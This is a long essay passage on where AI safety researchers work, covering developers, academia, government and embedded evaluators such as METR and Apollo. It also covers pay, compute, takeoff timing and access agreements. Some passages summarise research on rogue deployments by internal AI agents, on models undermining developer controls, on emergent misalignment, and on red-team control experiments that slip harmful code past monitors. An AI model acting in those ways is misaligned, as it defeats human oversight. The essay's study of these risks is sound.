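On these figures, developers employ only 15% of technical safety researchers, which is probably an underestimate. The count lists 15 people at OpenAI, although OpenAI's Superalignment team alone had about 25 before it ended, and 30 at Google DeepMind, where a commenter thought the safety team had more than 40. But the count also misses people outside the companies. It lists 10 people at one Berkeley centre, where a member estimated 18, and it may omit university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety. Another commenter noticed that the author's figures for past years keep rising with each revision, and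 inferred that the field may be 50 to 100% larger than the count suggests.

In her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. This count is four times the 2025 figure for developers. Six months of hiring can't explain a gap that large, so the two counts must define safety work differently. The summary notes that Olson's definition is unclear, and it could include staff who moderate content or write policy.

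If Olson's number and the rest of the 2025 count are right, developers employ about 42% of technical safety researchers. If the groups outside developers are twice as large as counted, the share falls to 27%. The sources also disagree about which company has the most. The 2025 count puts Anthropic first, with 40 people, while Olson's figures put OpenAI first, with about 200. An argument about how to divide the field should therefore not depend on whether developers employ a quarter of its researchers or two-fifths.

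Both counts are also out of date. Anthropic's total staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). Much of the recent hiring is in sales. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, though adverts don't show how many people a company hires. A company's safety team can therefore grow quickly while becoming a smaller share of its staff.

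### Pay and computing power

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). About $1.1 billion of that was shares. The rest, which covers salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax, averages roughly $450,000 a year per employee across all staff, from sales to executives. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level research staff at about $550,000 a year in late 2025.

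Public employers pay far less than AI developers. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised research scientist posts at £65,000 to £145,000. A senior scientist at the top of that range, about $190,000, could nearly triple their pay by taking a mid-level job at Anthropic. The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year, which limits what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's American counterpart, can normally offer. A doctoral student on a US National Science Foundation fellowship received $37,000.

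A donor who wants more safety research can hire several people outside the companies for the price of one inside. But the developer pays the insider's salary, so the insider uses none of the field's scarce funding. The field's main loss is the work that person would have done elsewhere.

The gap in computing power is wider still. Isambard-AI, the most powerful public machine in Britain, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, when xAI's largest data centre had about 200,000. A safety team with 1% of those chips would have 2,000, more than a third as many as Isambard-AI, which Britain's scientists share. Even the poorly supplied Superalignment team probably had more computing power than most university groups.

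Developers also have much more AI labour. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors that in April 2026 the value of its own use of Claude, at customer prices, overtook its monthly wage bill excluding shares. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. A university, unlike Anthropic, has to pay customer prices, so matching the April level for one researcher would cost it something like $450,000 a year, as much as twelve doctoral fellowships. As research automation advances, the gap between well-funded and poorly funded groups will depend less on how many people they have and more on how many AI agents they can afford to run.

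### What each place can do

If only pay and access to chips mattered, every safety researcher should work at a developer. Developers also have models they haven't released. OpenAI's staff, for example, tested GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers never got to use, and a university group couldn't have done that work whatever salaries it offered.

Universities can study questions that companies would prefer to avoid. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing and models. In its 2025 edition the average fell from 58 to 40, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. The researchers had changed some of the criteria since the previous year, so the fall may overstate the decline in disclosure. A developer's own staff would have trouble publishing a ranking like this,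 and few rivals would believe it.

Academics can also work on a question for years without showing that it helps a product. The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, for example, took two years. Some questions in safety research are slow to answer too, such as whether anyone can prove that a training method gives a model the aims its designers intended. A company racing its competitors has little reason to fund an answer that may take a decade.

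Universities' other main function is training newcomers. Nonprofits also do some of this training. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. A review of the field's hiring needs found plenty of capable junior researchers in technical work but too few senior people to mentor them. Senior researchers are also the people developers most want to hire. In 2025 an AI governance academic argued that careers advice steering people towards the companies had helped to erode academic training in AI safety and had given funders the impression that all the exciting work was happening inside them.

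The same academic had worked with OpenAI staff on a 2020 report that recommended independent oversight, and the collaboration made the academic trust the company more. OpenAI was meanwhile using the exit terms that Kokotajlo later refused to sign. The academic concluded that the joint report had probably made OpenAI look more trustworthy than it was. University researchers also lend a company credibility, so they can help it in ways they would regret even without working there.

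Governments can force a company to disclose information, which no university or evaluator can do. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In such a case, a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. The US government's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting the same week. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in hacking and biology and on the control of models, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of setting up a way to report incidents.

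The lawsuits concern harm to children, which is very different from misalignment in an internal model, and the reporting system didn't yet exist. But the attorneys general didn't need a new law, and officials who understand AI well enough to spot a breach of existing law can act now.

Few safety researchers work in government. The 2025 count has 75 people at the UK institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at CAISI. If the value of a team grows with the square root of its size, as in the earlier example of three developers, one more person adds about six times as much to a team of 10 as to a developer's team of 373. Safety work at that developer would have to matter about six times as much as work at CAISI for the job there to be the better choice. If CAISI really has 40 people, the factor falls to three. This assumes that officials can use what they know, which won't always be true.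 The UK institute, for example, started without legal power to demand models from companies, so its access has depended on their consent.

### Gathering at one company

Carlsmith discusses the worry that Anthropic is taking too much of the field's talent, and lists several ways this could do harm. People who work together may come to think alike. Others may hesitate to criticise a company where their friends work or where they hope to get a job. Some researchers would contribute more at places with fewer safety researchers, and the whole field would suffer if something went wrong at Anthropic. He thinks the concern is real, and that safety researchers should think hard about whether one more person at Anthropic adds as much as one more at a nonprofit, in government or at another AI company.

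How concentrated the field is depends on the measure. In July 2026, the request for US support in pacing automated AI research had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google, a far larger company. Signatures are a poor measure of who does safety work, since people in any job could sign, and Anthropic staff risked little by signing because Amodei had signed too. But they suggest that nearly half of the developers' employees who are worried enough to sign such a request work at Anthropic.

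Researchers who think alike can all miss the same flaw. Suppose each research group has a 10% chance of sharing a blind spot that hides a particular flaw in a model from all its members. If everybody works in one group, the field misses the flaw 10% of the time, however many people it has. With two groups whose blind spots are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. Real groups aren't that independent. Researchers at Anthropic and at a university may have trained in the same programme, read the same forum and learned from the same few mentors, so a second employer gives less protection than in this example. Hiring from other disciplines might help more.

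The risk of relying on one developer is less speculative, since OpenAI has already disbanded its Superalignment team. Relying on Anthropic could also fail if the company fell behind, restricted its best models to a few staff, or lost its early recruits now that they can sell shares.

Defenders of concentration can reply that good colleagues make each other more productive. Someone with an idea for an experiment at Anthropic can find an expert on model internals nearby and a cluster to run it on. Carlsmith counts having more colleagues with a similar focus as a benefit of going there. If doubling a team multiplied its output by 2.3, one team of 100 would produce 15% more than two teams of 50.

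If each site has a 10% chance of losing its safety team altogether, the single team still has the higher expected output, at 2.07 against 1.8, where one team of 50 produces 1. But it leaves the field with nothing 10% of the time, compared with 1% for two teams at separate companies. The single team is better if more research always helps, but two teams are better if the main need is for somebody competent to be in place when a jump begins, because losing everyone is then far worse than losing half.

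The increasing returns from grouping researchers together probably don't last. The first few colleagues supply most of the missing skills, and after that people spend more time coordinating. Researchers can also collaborate across employers on anything they're free to publish. So the productivity argument is a good reason to avoid placing researchers alone at separate institutions, but a weak reason to add one more safety researcher to a company that already has 99.

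Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite his worry about concentrating safety researchers there. He thinks his particular opportunity there is notably better than his options elsewhere, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration. That may be right for one person, but if every candidate with an unusually good offer from Anthropic reasons the same way, the field ends up with the concentration he worries about. Funders and hiring managers elsewhere are best placed to correct this, because they can make the other offers better.

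### How takeoff speed changes the split

Universities and governments need years to build up their capacity, so their value depends heavily on when takeoff comes. Take a senior researcher who could either do research at a developer or spend all their time supervising students. Suppose a supervisor takes on one student a year, each student needs four years of training, and each graduate then does as much as the supervisor would have done alone. By the time takeoff begins, the two choices have produced this much research, measured in years of one person's work:

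| Years until takeoff | Supervisor's own research at a developer | Research by former students |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 21 |

Supervising students is the better use of a senior researcher's time only if takeoff is about eight years away or more. If half of the graduates go into other work, the break-even point moves to ten years, though the research students do while they train shortens it again. If Kokotajlo is right to expect takeoff before 2029, a student who starts a four-year doctorate now will graduate too late. On Erdil's median of 2040, supervising is clearly better. Short programmes like MATS avoid much of this delay, but they work best for people who already have most of the skills.

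New government bodies face the same delay. The UK institute had about 75 people by September 2025, roughly two years after it began. A country that hired for a new institute at the same rate would have about 19 people at the end of a six-month jump, and most of them would still be learning the job.

In a fast takeoff, there would be no time to build new institutions, so only existing ones could help. Outside capacity lost to the developers could not be replaced in time, which counts against the view that a fast takeoff justifies moving every safety researcher there. If one of CAISI's 10 experts leaves for a developer in 2027 and takeoff begins that summer, the US government has to respond with nine, whereas in a slow takeoff it could train a successor. The prospect of a fast takeoff therefore strengthens the case against drawing researchers away from small public teams, though it weakens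 the case for starting long projects such as doctoral training.

University researchers can't do much during a takeoff that lasts a few months, but they can drop ten-year questions now and spend the remaining time on methods a developer could adopt. A researcher who believes takeoff is near may contribute more by changing topics than by changing employers. If takeoff turns out to be slow, the field will have lost some of its long-term work, so it makes sense for only some academics to switch topics.

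### Secondments, joint posts and public computing

A secondment lets one person serve two institutions, because an employee works somewhere else for a fixed period and then returns. Under American law, staff of universities and many nonprofits can work in a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, while staying on their own employer's payroll. This partly solves the pay problem and gives the agency an expert it couldn't have recruited.

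The scheme doesn't cover staff of private companies. A developer's employee could join the government directly, but a criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so they would usually have to sell their shares first. That rule is sensible, but someone who expects to return to Anthropic in a year has a reason to be gentle with it even after selling their shares. Secondments from government to a developer carry less of this risk, provided that the official returns.

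If takeoff is fast, the main benefit of a secondment comes after the researcher returns. A researcher who spent 2026 at a government institute and then went back to a university would already have a background check, know which official to call and understand what evidence that official needs. Getting any one of these during a fast takeoff could take weeks or months.

Joint posts have a mixed record. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, helped to found Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists both groups as active, with 9 people in his university group and 15 at the nonprofit. But Sam Bowman's five-person alignment group at New York University closed in 2024, after he had gone to work at Anthropic. When one employer has far more money and better models, a researcher in a joint post tends to shift towards that employer. A university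 that wants to keep its share of the researcher's time should probably put student supervision into the contract.

Publicly funded computing lets researchers stay where they are. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for a service that lets academics examine the inner workings of large open models without owning the machines to run them. In Britain, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025, a £15 million fund for outside alignment research whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic spent about that much on staff per day in the third quarter of 2026.

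More chips would help universities train students on realistic experiments and check published results, but they wouldn't give anyone access to an unreleased model. In a fast takeoff, the chips would be useful only if someone had already decided who gets them. A government could set those rules now, so that a public machine like Isambard-AI would switch to urgent safety work within days, with user accounts and software ready for the groups that would need them.

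## Outside evaluators given access inside developers

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for an outside body such as METR, can sometimes test models that the developer has kept to itself. More public computing wouldn't give universities that access. Embedded evaluation weakens the claim that only insiders can act in time, because if outsiders can see an unreleased model as early as employees do, the field needs fewer employees to watch for danger. It may still need employees to respond.

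### From reading reports to working on site

In 2025 METR learned about Anthropic's internal risks mostly by reading what the company wrote. That summer Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after seeing both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. It had never had so much access for an evaluation.

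Reading a report can reveal flaws in its argument. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was also too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Based on the survey alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

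Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to the company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to stop, and it expected this to change within months.

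In September Amodei made a larger commitment, that Anthropic would give a team of embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and assess training as well as finished models. He wanted every frontier developer to do the same, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for embedding evaluators. Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release, but the attack on Hugging Face came from models much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

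On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started work. Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working on narrower terms with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

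OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
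- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

### What the agreements allow

The agreements differ a great deal, even between the same two organisations.

| Arrangement | Access and payment | Publication | Redaction | How the company can limit or end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's exercise at four companies, early 2026 | Most capable internal models and private information | No company could veto the report | Each company could remove its own non-public information | Could leave silently partway through |
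| METR's study of Anthropic's pace, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews; no fee, but free use of Claude | METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Could refuse individual requests |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic could remove any part, but removed nothing | Could block publication |
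| METR's team of six at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can remove some sensitive findings | Can withdraw access, since no law requires it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and records; no fee, but free computing | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can ask for cuts to non-public information | Approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |

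METR was still studying Anthropic's pace when the company announced its terms for the team of six, but the study had its own, broader redaction rule.

For a fast takeoff, the most damaging restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the one on internal-only models. Transluce will test at least one of these models but can't tell the public what it finds, and the insider argument assumes that danger shows first in systems the developer hasn't released. But Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could then learn of a danger from people who don't report to OpenAI's managers, which is a gain even if nobody else hears about it.

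Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information is missing.

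Transluce says that its access isn't "employee-like", and Mowshowitz concludes that the whole programme falls short of Altman's pledge. By 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI and Transluce intend to agree on broader access in early 2027, so these limits may be temporary. But if a jump began this winter, the evaluators would have the access they have now.

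### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

METR's study of Anthropic is the best example so far of what evaluators can learn on site. The team's work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed staff and had internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. Anthropic also shared training measurements and forecasts for a future model. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa reports that it never asked to.

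The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025. METR then weighed this result with the interviews and private data to reach an overall judgement.

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
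| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If the main figure is right, Anthropic's models improved in one year by about as much as they would have in two years at the old rate. But the confidence interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and assumptions about task difficulty, which are why the other analyses give such different answers. To explain why the figure is lower with other developers included, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

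METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and each cause adds its share of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, rather than doubling it.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though it thought factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try many more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR's team didn't all agree about the doubling. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers described "signs of life".

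Access to internal data probably changed the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that recent internal models raised it from about 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, to about 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-informed people outside the companies, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But Anthropic's private report had already put the figure just below two, so the evaluators did more to inform outsiders than to discover something the company had missed.

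The public still can't check much of their work. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would most want when judging whether the research loop will run away. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed what it had seen but couldn't describe. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that the redactions made the study harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious argument for secrecy, but a company could make it about almost any evidence of a fast takeoff, and it would grow stronger as the takeoff sped up.

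Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That autumn Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would monitor key measurements of its work, including compute allocation. The case shows that even an evaluator already working inside the company depends heavily on its cooperation from week to week.

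### A low risk for a temporary reason

While the study was still under way, METR published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

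They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A verdict that models are safe because their abilities are limited goes out of date as newer models become more capable. The report covered models as of 15 July, and the review came out 97 days later. At double its earlier speed, Anthropic would have made about six months of progress at the old rate in that time. If the July models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, readers in October had little reason to assume the same about the newest internal model. The strongest argument for the October arrangement is that evaluators who stay inside the company can update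 such a verdict faster than evaluators who wait for the next report.

### Whether METR is independent enough

The writer SE Gyges rejected the idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a month before METR's team of six started. Gyges argued that METR isn't independent, doesn't have enough staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and that presenting such an arrangement as a meaningful check looked like an attempt to evade real oversight.

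Criticism of METR's independence relies partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and suspects that METR would have to withdraw if it followed the same rules.

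Critics have since gained more evidence. One member of the team that studied Anthropic's pace had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review their work. It also conceded that criticising redactions could cost it future access. After the exercise at four companies, METR admitted that the need for good relations had affected the exercise's design and some of its own judgement calls. For example, it had offered the companies a silent exit, set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to the risk. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

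METR has nevertheless published conclusions that it wouldn't have written if it mainly wanted to please Anthropic. It found the company's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it thought the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they hadn't. But each time METR also agreed that the risk was low, so it didn't tell Anthropic to stop doing anything. Nobody has yet seen how METR would behave if it thought the company should halt a training run.

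The team is small. Two and a half people spent 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, on a single question. Even if the six people now at Anthropic could divide that work perfectly, they would need nearly five weeks to repeat the study, which is longer than a one-month jump. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and the evaluators can follow only a small part of their work.

A member of METR's staff had argued earlier that companies' willingness to share information limits this kind of work more than METR's capacity or expertise does. The study supports that view, because extra staff wouldn't have restored the redacted evidence or the cancelled compute check. Capacity and expertise matter too, but only the company can decide to share more information. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy work at Hugging Face, added that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

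Gyges is right about authority, and METR has never really claimed otherwise. Before any of these agreements, METR's staff were trying to correct the impression that it officially oversaw the companies and would warn everyone if something alarming happened. They worried that this belief could itself become safetywashing.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Refusing that much money is good evidence of independent motives, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work.

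### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei defended embedding outside evaluators by comparing it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. American regulators have long kept resident examiners at the largest banks. In both cases, an outsider with a desk in the building reads internal documents and questions staff.

Federal bank examiners have legal powers that these outside evaluators lack. An examiner may inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't choose its examiner or refuse to answer because the subject is commercially sensitive. The regulator can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, with immediate effect in urgent cases, and can remove its officers. METR can ask Anthropic for documents, but in METR's study the company could decline. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval even for the people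 it sends.

The law also protects examiners' independence. A senior examiner who has recently supervised a bank can't take a job there for a year after leaving the regulator. No such law covers METR's staff, though OpenAI's rules for its embedded evaluators include conflict disclosures and a cooling-off period.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors don't learn when an examiner is worried about their bank. METR publicly reported that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. Being able to publish matters a great deal while no regulator has the power to act on such a finding, because METR's warnings can then work only by changing what the public, politicians and rival companies believe.

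Regulators don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them. Depositors then withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators were able to close the bank the next morning because the law already let them take over a failing bank. Embedded evaluators at an AI company might find a problem just as early, but no official has a comparable power to shut down a training run.

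Congress could fill part of this gap without creating a new regulator. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants it to demand METR's unredacted report. A subpoena would let Congress read the redacted material without exposing secrets to competitors, provided that it kept the report confidential, but officials would still need someone who could understand it.

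### Whether evaluators could act during a jump

Embedded evaluators can shorten the first two stages of an outsider's response, finding out about a danger and studying it. In the invented example of response times, suppose they can do both in six weeks, as fast as employees. Suppose also that the company takes a week to review what they plan to publish, which is about the time between the end of METR's study and its publication.

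| Who responds | Noticing and studying | Company review | Getting a decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 6 weeks | None | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Evaluators, if managers listen | 6 weeks | None | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Evaluators, if managers refuse and they persuade someone outside | 6 weeks | 1 week | 9 weeks | 16 weeks |

All of them would be in time for a six-month jump and none for a one-month jump. This is an optimistic case, because six evaluators would have to notice what thousands of employees might miss, and managers may be less patient with outsiders. Even so, it undermines the claim that only employees can respond in time to a jump of several months. It does little to weaken the claim that only the company can act, because the evaluators need a manager or an official to make the decision.

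With some preparation, outside evaluators could do their work during a shorter jump. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Anthropic had created a 14-day interval before its staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research. Two weeks is too short for the six-week study in the example, but evaluators with finished tests could run them before the model started to help build its successor. They would need to use the model directly, which METR did not do in its study. METR's planned work at OpenAI would start even earlier, because it covers a training run and the intermediate versions of the model.

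A company could also let evaluators pause its activities. OpenAI's own staff can already pause an activity after a security alert. OpenAI could give an embedded team the same power and let an executive overrule the team only in writing, with a copy to the board. Transluce's terms fall far short of this. The closest provision is its right to take a dispute about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release. That helps with a product launch, but the committee would need similar power over internal use to matter in a fast takeoff.

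An agreement with a company is also weakest during a jump, when the company has the most to hide from competitors and may think it has no time for visitors. The dispute over the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed could make employees more cautious about talking to evaluators too. If evaluators lose their access, their departure could serve as a warning, but only if they are allowed to announce it. METR's exercise in early 2026 would not have provided this warning, because any of the four companies could have left without the public finding out. Transluce's terms are better in this respect, since it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

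Unlike employees, evaluators can work with several developers, whatever powers they have. A researcher who joins Anthropic is tied to Anthropic, whereas METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta within a single year. If another developer took the lead, METR could move people there, and it might already have agreed terms and know the staff. That could save much of the seven months that a researcher changing jobs needed in the earlier example. It would work only if the new leader still wanted evaluators inside, so agreements that specify in advance what happens when research speeds up would be more useful than ones that expire after six weeks.

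## What researchers without inside access can do

Most safety researchers will never work inside a developer, whether as employees or embedded evaluators. They can use publicly available or downloadable models, published research, and any contacts they have in companies and government. In the earlier response-time example, outsiders needed nine months, including four to study the problem. They can finish that study before a jump begins, but someone with access then has to use the result.

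| Route | What to finish before a jump | What still works during it | Who has to pick it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on open-weight models | Findings about how training goes wrong | Quick checks of a suspected problem on a weaker model | Staff who train or test the developer's models |
| Exportable research | Working code, with its costs measured | Answering questions from the people installing it | Engineers on the safety team |
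| Tests and standards | Tests that run without their makers, and agreed thresholds | Running the tests on each new version | The testing team, and managers who accept the threshold |
| Advice to lawmakers | Draft laws and briefed officials | Explaining evidence and adapting a draft | Officials, and company staff who can supply the facts |
| Joining late | Background checks, skills and contacts | Most of the work | Managers willing to let outsiders in |

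### Research on open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so outsiders can retrain it on bad data, remove its safeguards or read its activations, the internal signals it produces as it works. Companies that only sell access to a model rarely allow any of this.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in spring 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the lag depends on how it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

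The gap is usually wider for hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the top open model at the upper end of the current range. The longest estimate is from the American institute CAISI, which judged DeepSeek V4 to be eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

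All of these figures compare released models. If a developer's internal models are two months ahead of its public ones, a researcher using an open model that lags the public ones by four months is six months behind the internal ones. Suppose the developer then starts to progress at 20 times the normal speed while open-weight companies keep their old pace. After one month, the developer has made 20 months of ordinary progress and the others one, so the gap has grown from 6 months to 25.

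Researchers can still use open models to find out how training can go wrong. If a training method makes a weak model deceptive, developers have a reason to check whether it does the same to a strong one. But if the weak model stays honest, that is little evidence that the strong one will, because the strong one may be able to deceive people in ways the weak one can't. Similarly, methods for catching deception may work on open models only because those models are bad at hiding it.

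Findings may not carry over even between models of similar ability. Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, but that small changes late in training can greatly affect how badly a model behaves. Outsiders also can't see most of the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full data recipe.

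The supply of open models isn't guaranteed either. Mozilla, which favours open source, reports that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Three cases of developers using outside work

The first case is AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it might be working against its developer. Redwood Research published its first paper on the subject in December 2023. In the experiments, a strong, untrusted model wrote code, a weaker, trusted model checked it, and people reviewed the most suspicious pieces. The researchers then played the part of the strong model and tried to get harmful code past the checks. This let them compare protocols by how much useful work got done and how often an attack succeeded.

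Shah named Redwood's work on AI control when asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most. His team had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's distinction between trusted and untrusted models, and its way of evaluating protocols, influenced how he thought about the problem. He expected control to be the medium-term basis for arguing that Gemini is safe from misalignment when Google uses it internally. Two years after the first paper, this argument was still only planned.

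The second case began in February 2025, when a group that included Owain Evans, who runs an independent research group, published a finding called emergent misalignment. A model they had trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code also gave malicious answers about unrelated subjects. In October, researchers inside and outside Anthropic separately published a remedy, inoculation prompting. The developer explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training, so the model learns to treat it as something it does on request. The developer then leaves out the request when people use the model. Anthropic credits the outside team with the name and warns that effective prompts are hard to pick in advance. By November, Anthropic was using the technique to train Claude.

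The outsiders' main contribution here was to identify the problem, since Anthropic's own staff also came up with the remedy. Eight of the nine months passed between the two publications, and the company adopted the remedy within weeks of the second.

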